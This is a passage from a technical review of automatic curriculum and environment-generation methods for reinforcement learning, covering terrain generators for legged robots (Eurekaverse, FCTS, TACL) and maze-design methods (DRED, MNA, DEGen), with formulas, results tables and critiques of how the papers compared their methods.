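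On 20 kinds of simulated test obstacle, Eurekaverse's controllers reached nearly two more of the eight goals than controllers trained on hand-designed courses, and did almost as well as controllers trained on the test courses themselves. Training on only the first round's terrain, or only the last round's, did worse. Asking for harder courses every round without reporting results also did worse, keeping pace at first and then declining. Liang and colleagues originally replayed earlier terrain according to learning progress as well, but dropped this when better promotion thresholds made it unnecessary.

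A controller trained on randomly placed ramps and boxes learned nothing useful. This was a weak baseline because the obstacles were between half and twice the robot's size, and training apparently lacked the kind of easy stage that had helped several robots in the quadruped benchmark.

On a real Unitree Go1, the controller jumped gaps of up to 75 cm, climbed boxes over 50 cm high and walked up a 30-degree ramp. A controller trained on hand-designed courses did worse in most settings and damaged the robot on the ramp, so the researchers stopped those trials.

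### FCTS: showing the generator where the robot failed

*FCTS* (Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Eurekaverse because an average does not show which obstacle stopped the robot. The criticism is slightly overstated, since the goals come in order and the number reached gives a rough location. But GPT-4o still has no record of how the robot fell or what the ground looked like there.

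FCTS (Failure-Guided Curriculum Tree Search) provides that record. Before the search starts, a language model writes a fixed set of test courses. For each controller, 512 simulated robots attempt every course, and the system finds the point where they most often stop. It records the cause, the robot's tilt, an 8 × 8 meter height map and images of the spot.

The language model then writes one terrain that reproduces the failure, one that varies it and one that combines the two. The controller spends half its training on these and half on earlier terrain. If a training run lowers the controller's estimated value by more than a set tolerance, that run's terrain is not used again.

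Different training runs can start from the same controller, so the possibilities form a tree in which each node is a controller. FCTS chooses which one to train further by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs have used to choose moves. Starting from the original controller, it repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest score:

$$S = Q + c\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1 + N_{\text{child}}}$$

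Q is the best value found in the branch so far, the N terms count visits, and c sets how much the search favors branches with few visits. If c = 0.2 and the parent has had nine visits, a branch with Q = 0.62 and five visits scores 0.62 + 0.2 × 3/6 = 0.72. A branch with Q = 0.55 and one visit scores 0.55 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.85, so the search tries it despite its lower Q because it has had fewer visits.

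FCTS values a controller by the average share of the test courses that robots cover after further training from it. It estimates this with three trial continuations of two training runs each, which it then discards. Terrain that prepares the controller for later gains can therefore count as valuable even without immediate improvement.

Parameswaran and colleagues tested the controllers in simulated reconstructions of two real sites, one covered in debris and one with exposed beams. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Extreme Parkour" is a hand-designed curriculum, and the third column is Eurekaverse given the same examples of test terrain as FCTS. The debris rows are for routes that an algorithm laid out by roughness.

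| Route | Extreme Parkour | Eurekaverse | Eurekaverse with examples | FCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris, easy | 29.8 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 84.0 |
| Debris, medium | 23.9 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 85.8 |
| Debris, hard | 11.8 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 44.7 |
| Debris, very hard | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| Beams, medium | 0.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| Beams, hard | 10.9 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 27.7 |

The comparison favors FCTS because its search produces a collection of controllers, and the researchers pick the one that performs best on the same reconstructed site where they report results. They describe no such choice for the baselines. Selection alone probably can't explain a lead of 57 points on the medium debris route, but it makes the narrow lead on the hard beam route unconvincing. The comparison also doesn't include FCTS without the tree search, or with the search but without located failures, so the results don't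 show which of the two helped.

The FCTS paper describes no check for impossible terrain. FCTS relies on the learner's own difficulty schedule, which starts with easier versions of each course, and on discarding terrain that did harm. A real Boston Dynamics Spot crossed a pallet, a raised block and a descending staircase with an FCTS controller, but the paper gives no success rate for it.

### Stairs assembled from tiles

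Wave function collapse, an algorithm from video-game design, builds a layout from a fixed set of tiles and rules about which tiles may touch. For example, if a staircase tile ends 40 cm above the floor, the next tile must begin at 40 cm. At first, every cell of a grid could hold any tile. The algorithm chooses a tile for one cell, rules out tiles that no longer fit in the neighboring cells, and repeats until the grid is full.

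*PGTT* (Ntagkas, Kiourt and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) used it to arrange straight stairs, corners and flat floor on a 5 × 5 grid, with the robot starting in the middle. Training has four levels, with step heights of 1 to 3 cm at the first and 1 to 13 cm at the last.

The signal for moving up is how well the robot follows its commanded speed and turning rate. Each step scores

$$e^{-(v - v_{\text{cmd}})^2/0.25}$$

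where v is the speed and v_cmd the command, and both averages must reach 0.65. A steady error of 0.33 m/s gives exactly that. Training also has to level off before the next level begins. The layouts themselves are random and do not respond to particular failures. The tile rules prevent mismatched edges, while the designers avoid impossible stairs by limiting step height to what they judged the robot could climb.

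The PGTT controller succeeded on 84.8% of attempts over scattered obstacles, compared with 75.6% for the next best, and it climbed stairs on a real Unitree Go2 at up to 0.4 m/s. The difference between controllers comes from PGTT's reward for lifting the feet. Every controller in the comparison trained on the same tiles, so the experiment does not test whether tiles are better than a list of parameters.

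Terrain built from tiles can also include overhead obstacles, which a height map can't represent. In *Learning to walk in confined spaces using 3D representation*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2024) defined 1,570 tile types, built terrain from them and hung boxes above it. Their ANYmal robots learned to crouch under some obstacles and step over others, and crossed a mock collapsed building.

### TACL: choosing a route across a fixed map

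*Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TACL, which keeps one terrain map fixed and varies the robot's route across it. Each level is a list of waypoints on the map. The same platform can be easy to approach from the front and hard to approach diagonally after a sharp turn.

The current controller first tries random routes, and each stretch between two waypoints counts as a success or a failure. One network compresses the shape of the ground along the stretch, along with the previous stretch and the turn between them, into a short code. A second network learns to predict from that code the chance of failure, dᵢ. The sampler then looks for routes with a low energy:

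$$E = E_{\text{hard}} + \sum_i |d_i - d_{\text{target}}|$$

E_hard is a large penalty for leaving the map or placing waypoints on ground the robot cannot cross. The target is usually moderate, so the signal resembles learnability, but TACL predicts success instead of measuring it on each new route.

If the target failure rate is 0.5, stretches with predicted failure rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give an energy of 0.8. The sampler repeatedly makes small changes to the waypoints, always accepting a change that lowers the energy and sometimes accepting one that raises it. At a temperature of 0.1, it accepts a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%. The temperature falls during the search, so it accepts such increases less often.

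Liu and colleagues report gains of 56.3% over training without a curriculum and 18.5% over a handcrafted curriculum on the hardest terrain. Both are differences in percentage points. Success was 65.75% with the handcrafted curriculum and 84.25% with their method, a relative gain of 28%. The 56.3% figure doesn't exactly match any of the detailed results. Success rose from 39.57% to 94.54% on climbing platforms (55 points) and from 35.2% to 94.6% on random routes (59 points).

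The 18.5-point lead depends on when training stops:

| Hardest obstacles | Handcrafted, 5,000 epochs | Handcrafted, 50,000 epochs | TACL, 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 94% | 82% | 98% |
| Gaps | 78% | 30% | 96% |
| Parkour | 81% | 62% | 47% |
| Hurdles | 93% | 89% | 96% |
| Average | 86.5% | 65.75% | 84.25% |

After a tenth of the training, the handcrafted curriculum was slightly ahead of TACL's final result. It then got worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to practising the same fixed routes for too long. TACL has a clearer advantage when the robot approaches platforms from many directions, succeeding 98.42% of the time compared with 58.68% for the handcrafted curriculum. TACL is weak on the "parkour" obstacles, which require a particular maneuver that the robot rarely discovers on random routes.

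Without the compressed code, the prediction network's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 67.3%, and success on random routes fell from 94.6% to 47.4%. Liu and colleagues also transferred a controller to a real Go2 with a depth camera. Their "unstructured" training map consists of circular platforms and rectangular blocks whose height increases along the map, so it is much more orderly than a scanned disaster site.

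### Searching for terrain that defeats a fixed controller

Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, held the controller fixed and searched for its weaknesses. Each terrain is the sum of eight bumps or dips, with eight numbers per bump for its position, widths, edge steepness, rotation and height. At a point x, y along the bump's own axes, its height is

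$$w\,\exp\!\left(-\left|\frac{x}{\sigma_x}\right|^{2p_x}\right)\exp\!\left(-\left|\frac{y}{\sigma_y}\right|^{2p_y}\right)$$

where w is the peak height and the σ values set the widths. With p = 1 the bump is a smooth dome. With p = 4 it is a plateau with steep sides. Sixty-four numbers can therefore produce ledges, narrow platforms and trenches in many arrangements.

A quality-diversity algorithm looks for many kinds of failure, because a search for the single worst terrain would keep finding the same weakness. It fills an archive with one cell for each kind. The kinds depend on how the robot's penalties divide among steering errors, forward and sideways speed errors, hard footfalls and stumbles, and on whether its body hits the ground. Each cell keeps the terrain with the highest total penalty. The robot tries every terrain 20 times, and the score drops if the results vary, so that one unlucky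 fall does not count as a weakness.

For Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, the search found 930 terrains. One showed that the controller always veered to one side on platforms of a particular width, a behavior the researchers had not expected and might have missed with hand-made tests.

The signal is the penalty, with no estimate of regret and no guarantee that a robot could cross the terrain. The method is the same as the hostile generator used for mazes, with an added requirement for variety. The missing guarantee matters less for finding weaknesses than for training, but the researchers also trained with the archive. They continued training each controller on hand-made terrain alone, on a mixture that was half random terrain, or on a mixture that was half archive terrain. The random terrain had every bump at its full height or depth, because ordinary random draws were too easy.

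A simulated ANYmal's success rate on unseen archive terrain was 59.8% when trained on hand-made terrain alone, 87.6% with random terrain and 91.4% with the archive. Most of the gain therefore came from steep random bumps, which need no search. A run counted as a success if the robot's body did not hit the ground, so a robot stuck behind an obstacle would count as successful. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues did not test a real robot.

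### What one new terrain costs

Drawing eight random numbers takes almost no computation. In the quadruped benchmark, each round of training puts 32 robots on each of 256 terrains for 300 steps, so a run of a billion steps on Go1 can use about 104,000 different terrains. Each such run took roughly an hour on one graphics processor.

| Method | New terrains | Computing time | Per terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
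| Eight random numbers | 104,000 | about 1 GPU-hour | 0.03 GPU-seconds |
| Quality-diversity search, terrains tried | 200,000 | 16 GPU-hours | 0.3 GPU-seconds |
| Quality-diversity search, terrains kept | 930 | 16 GPU-hours | 1 GPU-minute |
| Eurekaverse | about 400 programs | 192 GPU-hours | 29 GPU-minutes |
| FCTS | about 75 programs | 24 hours (number of processors not given) | 19 minutes |

These are rough figures from different hardware. The quality-diversity row covers only testing, while the random, Eurekaverse and FCTS rows include training. Eurekaverse uses each program to make terrain at ten difficulties, but even after dividing by ten, each terrain takes several thousand times as much compute as eight random numbers.

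Writing the code accounts for little of this expense. Eurekaverse's GPT-4o calls cost about $15 per run, or 4 cents per usable program. Most of the expense comes from training controllers to find out which programs help, since the system trains eight per round and continues from at most two. FCTS needs even more training for this if each of its 25 additions to the tree really takes six temporary training runs as well as the one it keeps.

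## How the description of the environment limits the search

A generator can search only the levels that its description of the environment allows, whether that description is a grid of tiles, a list of page elements or eight numbers that define the terrain. The number of levels a description allows is a poor guide to how hard it is to find useful ones.

| Description | Possible levels | Result of training on random levels |
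|---|---|---|
| Maze, block or no block on 13 × 13 tiles | 2¹⁶⁹ ≈ 10⁵¹ | Learners solved almost every test maze after about 500 million steps |
| Website, 3,500 scraped primitives | 10³¹ | None published |
| Race track, 12 points on a 10 × 10 grid | 100¹² = 10²⁴ | Learners covered up to half of the average Formula 1 circuit |
| Website, 40 primitives | 10¹⁴ | Learners never began to learn |
| Terrain, eight numbers with ten settings each | 10⁸ | Two-legged walkers averaged 21 points out of about 300 |

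Gur and colleagues published the two website estimates. The other three are simple calculations made for this comparison, and they depend heavily on what counts as a different level. For example, there are 10⁴³ mazes if the number of blocks is fixed at 50, and 10¹⁵ tracks if the order of the points is ignored. The terrain estimate leaves out the random seed.

The learners, rewards and amounts of training also differed, so the table cannot rank the domains exactly. Still, random levels worked best in the largest space and badly in the smallest. Counting the possible levels treats all differences between them as equal. Adding a block in a corner that the learner never visits creates a new maze but leaves the task the same, while widening a pit from 1 to 10 can make a course impassable. Four other properties of a description matter more than the number of levels it allows.

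### Coverage

A description covers a target if some choice of its parameters produces that target. Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods cannot be expected to transfer when the free parameters do not match the target domain well enough, and that choosing those parameters can itself be hard.

Learners can sometimes cope with environments that the generator cannot produce exactly. No generator could draw the Formula 1 circuits with 12 points, but learners still drove much of them because they steer by the stretch of road around the car. Leaving out a whole kind of obstacle seems to hurt performance more. ACCEL's two-legged walkers rarely managed stairs when they trained on courses described by only five numbers, which left stairs out. This is partly because stairs are hard in themselves, as they were also ACCEL's worst test when the description included them.

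A description can also allow too many environments. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) built a grid world where green moss tends to be near the goal and orange lava far from it. The learner sees only its immediate surroundings, so it does best by exploring near moss and avoiding lava. The same simulator can build levels with the opposite pattern. Those levels are solvable and may have high regret, so regret scores may not exclude them, but they teach the learner to search in the wrong places.

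Garcin and colleagues assume that the developer has some example levels from the intended task, 512 in their case. An agent trained only on these may memorize them. The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark. A simple classifier could then identify the current level from an agent's internal activity 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Choosing which levels to replay by their value-prediction error lowered the classifier's accuracy to 35%.

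DRED (data-regularized environment design) therefore adds new levels that resemble the examples:

1. Before training, a network learns to compress each example into a short code and rebuild the level from it.
2. During training, DRED takes pairs of examples, chooses codes that lie between them and turns those codes into new levels.
3. The learner plays each new level without training on it. DRED considers a level for storage only if the learner solved it at least once, and keeps it if it scores higher than the worst generated level in the store.
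4. The learner trains mostly on the original examples at first. The weight on the whole store, including the generated levels, rises steadily during training.

On 2,048 held-out levels, DRED's learners earned 1.2 times the return of the next best baseline. They solved about twice as many unusual levels that still fit the intended task, and three times as many levels with nine times the area. ACCEL and robust replay did poorly even on the 512 examples, because their training had drifted towards other tasks.

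When Garcin and colleagues replaced DRED's trained network with ACCEL's editor, which edits the examples at random, the method performed almost as well and ranked second only to DRED. ACCEL did much worse when they filled its store with the 512 examples but let edited levels in freely from the start. The examples helped most when they dominated early training. Garcin and colleagues tested level generation only in this grid world.

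### Density

Density is the share of levels that are useful to the learner at its current ability, so it changes during training. A description that contains every target can still have a very low density. For example, on the walker's courses, ALP-GMM worked with two parameters but fell behind replay with eight.

Rutherford and colleagues collected figures that give a rough idea of density. They averaged learnability, which cannot exceed 0.25, and success rates over the course of training, both for random levels and for the levels that each method had stored:

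| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
| Stored by replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| Stored by replay, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| Stored by ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
| Stored by ACCEL, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Selected by learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

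The learner solved most of the random levels almost every time and the rest almost never. If a useful level has a learnability of about 0.22 and all others have zero, roughly one random level in 20 was useful. Replay and ACCEL store levels in order to concentrate the useful ones, but the share of useful levels in their stores was hardly higher. Both methods chose levels by estimated regret, and had mostly collected levels that the learner could already solve.

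For the simulated wheeled robot, Rutherford and colleagues' method generates 5,000 random levels every 50 updates and keeps the 100 with the highest learnability. When one level in 20 is useful, each batch contains about 250 useful levels, but if only one in a million were useful, a batch would usually contain none. They acknowledge that random generation may become infeasible when the space is vast, because it will rarely produce a valid level.

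Scoring solvable levels by the failure rate, 1 − p, which is close to true regret in this task, matched learnability, p(1 − p). The same score did badly when applied to all random levels, because it favored impossible ones. A score that treated all partly solved levels alike did worse than learnability but still beat replay and ACCEL on the robot, so a large part of the gain came from discarding levels that were always or never solved.

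The benefit of a curriculum also depends on how common easy levels are. Rutherford and colleagues tested learners on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested each learner on the levels where it did worst to reduce the effect of bad luck. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the learnability method clearly did best on these levels. In mazes with at most 30 blocks, domain randomization did about as well as the curricula, but a curriculum still helped the robot on easier maps.

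Their experiments covered one or several wheeled robots, mazes, and XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules change from task to task. These tasks all end in clear success or failure, whereas the walker earns reward for any progress, so the finding may not apply to it. Liu and Chen still used positive value loss to select the walker's courses in 2026, with good results.

### A rare but necessary kind of level

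Mead and colleagues studied a case in which useful levels are rare and hard to recognize. They added a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most random mazes the learner can ignore the key and treat the door as a wall, because it needs the key only if the door blocks every route to the goal.

They argue that the usual regret estimates overlook such mazes. Positive value loss rewards attempts that go better than the learner predicted, whereas a hard maze usually goes worse. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one good attempt. Their replacement, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), measures how far the learner's prospects fall from their highest point:

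$$G_t^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le k \le n} R_t^{(k)} - R_t^{(n)}$$

$$R_t^{(k)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})$$

Here R is the reward collected over k steps plus the return predicted after them. Suppose there is no reward or discounting, and the predictions at three successive moments are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. Then G is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for n = 2. If the prediction of 0.7 was right, a better policy could have earned that much, and this attempt fell about 0.5 short. MNA combines the values of G for different n, with less weight on longer spans, and averages the result over the attempt.

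The reasoning assumes a deterministic environment and accurate predictions. An overoptimistic prediction could give an impossible maze a high score, so MNA assigns zero to any level the learner has never solved. Like learnability, it therefore also assigns zero to solvable mazes that are slightly too hard for the learner.

The tests used eight hand-designed mazes for each version of the task, with eight training runs per method. All the test mazes in the second version require the key.

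| Training method | Plain mazes | Mazes with a key |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% |
| Selection by learnability | 88% | 68% |
| Replay, positive value loss | 75% | 3% |
| Replay, Maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% |
| Replay, MNA | 92% | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% |
| ACCEL, Maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% |

Replay with the older scores did worse on the key mazes than training with no curriculum, probably because it kept returning to mazes that did not need the key. Changing only the score, with the same description and random generator, raised replay's success rate from 3% to 84%. The low density of key mazes was therefore only part of the problem. The method also has to identify these mazes when the generator produces them.

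### Smoothness

A description is smooth if a small edit changes the learner's regret only a little, as ACCEL assumes.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* tested copies of the learner, saved after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates, on successive edited generations of one maze. All four copies could solve the 27th generation, where the least-trained copy had the highest positive value loss. By the 63rd generation, only the two most-trained copies earned a high return. In this example, difficulty therefore grew over dozens of edits, at roughly the learner's pace.

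Regret changes less smoothly in the mazes with keys. Suppose a learner has never used a key, and a maze has an open route beside the locked door. The learner earns close to the best return, so its regret is near zero. If one added block closes the open route, the locked door is the only way through. The best return might then be 0.8 while the learner's is 0, so a single edit has raised the regret by about 0.8.

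Even so, ACCEL did slightly better than replay when both used MNA and trained on 13 × 13 grids. On larger training grids it did worse, with 57% against replay's 77% at 17 × 17 and 31% against 43% at 21 × 21. Mead and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Their ACCEL makes 20 edits at a time at any grid size, so it may need more generations to turn a large maze into one that requires the key.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto storage squares, has smoother edits but very few usable random levels, because one unreachable box makes the whole puzzle impossible. Domain randomization solved none of the 20 test puzzles, and selection by learnability solved 2%. One of ACCEL's edits adds or removes a box together with its storage square, which changes the difficulty in small steps. With Maximum Monte Carlo as the score, ACCEL solved 51% and replay solved 36%. With MNA, replay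 again solved 36% but ACCEL solved only 21%, so MNA is not the better score everywhere, and smooth edits did not help with every score. Four of the 20 puzzles went unsolved by every method.

Recorded traffic scenes have no smoothness at all when an identification number is the only parameter.

### Attribution

PAIRED's maze generator receives one reward after placing dozens of objects, which makes attribution, or working out which placements led to the reward, difficult. Many of the blocks lie where the learner never goes, so they add noise. Attribution is harder still because the generator can place the same 50 blocks in 50! ≈ 3 × 10⁶⁴ different orders and produce the same maze.

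*CLUTR* replaces the sequence of choices with a single one. Its generator picks a short code, which a pretrained network turns into a level. To remove duplicate orderings, *CLUTR* sorts the positions in the training data wherever their order does not matter.

The CLUTR paper tests two parts of the method's design on race tracks. With unsorted data, CLUTR's return fell by 31%, even though the network had ten times as many examples and trained five times as long. Letting the decoding network continue to learn from regret, instead of keeping it fixed, lowered the return by 29%, or by 10% with the flexible regret estimate. With the standard estimate, both variants still earned more than seven times PAIRED's return. These tests do not isolate the benefit of making one choice instead of many.

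CLUTR's best version scored 38% above domain randomization on the Formula 1 circuits and 16% above the original replay method, but 14% below robust replay. On 16 test mazes, its solve rate was 45% higher than PAIRED's with the standard regret estimate and 35% higher with the flexible one. The evidence for CLUTR comes only from these two domains. The benchmark of four-legged robots also described terrain with eight numbers, though not the same eight as the two-legged walker's, and PAIRED's generator set them all at once. PAIRED still did worse than robust replay on random terrain for four of the five robots, so simplifying attribution is not always enough.

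### DEGen: building the maze as the learner explores it

Mead and colleagues keep the sequence of choices but reward the generator along the way. Their method, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), works only because the learner sees a small part of the maze at a time:

1. The learner starts at a random position in a maze whose tiles are still undecided.
2. The generator fills every undecided tile in the learner's 5 × 5 view. It chooses a tile, then makes it a wall, an empty space, the goal, the key or the door. It can place only one goal, one key and one door.
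3. The learner acts. When its view reaches undecided tiles, the generator fills those before the learner moves again.
4. Each choice by the generator earns the part of the regret score that the learner produces before the generator's next choice.

The reward for the choice at generator step g is

$$r_g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=\tau(g)}^{\tau(g+1)-1} G_t$$

where τ(g) is the learner's time step when the generator makes that choice, G_t is the regret estimate at step t, and T is the length of the attempt. For example, a step forward reveals at most five new tiles. If the learner then takes eight steps among known tiles, with regret estimates that add up to 2.4 in an attempt of 100 steps, the generator receives 0.024 straight after filling those five tiles. Under PAIRED's arrangement, that amount would be part of one total at the end. DEGen also never spends choices on tiles that the learner does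 not see.

For comparison, Mead and colleagues trained a generator that also learns from MNA but builds the whole maze first. Its learners solved 34% of the plain test mazes and 8% of those with a key, compared with 96% and 93% for DEGen's learners. The whole-maze generator also produced much less varied mazes, so better attribution may not explain the whole gap. Even with its learner starting at a random position, it remained worse than domain randomization.

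When DEGen learned from either of two earlier rewards, positive value loss or Maximum Monte Carlo, it did no better than domain randomization and usually did worse.

Mead and colleagues then enlarged the training mazes while keeping the same key mazes as tests. All three methods in this comparison used MNA:

| Training grid | Updates | Replay | ACCEL | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 30,000 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
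| 17 × 17 | 15,000 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21 × 21 | 15,000 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

DEGen and replay tied at 17 × 17, and DEGen had a clear lead only at 21 × 21. The number of possible block layouts rises from about 10⁸⁷ to 10¹³³ between those two sizes, but DEGen's success rate barely changed. Replay's success rate fell, which fits the explanation that random mazes requiring the key become rarer as the grid grows.

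DEGen's runs on 13 × 13 grids took about 26 hours, compared with seven for replay and six for ACCEL. The table compares the methods after equal numbers of updates, so replay might have closed some of the gap if it had trained for as long as DEGen.

DEGen was tested on plain mazes, key mazes and Sokoban, all small grid worlds where it is easy to tell which parameters determine what the learner is about to see. In Sokoban it solved 49%, slightly less than the best version of ACCEL. Mead and colleagues expect identifying these parameters to be harder in 3D games and robotics. They suggest replacing the generator with a world model, a learned simulator that would produce the learner's observations directly.
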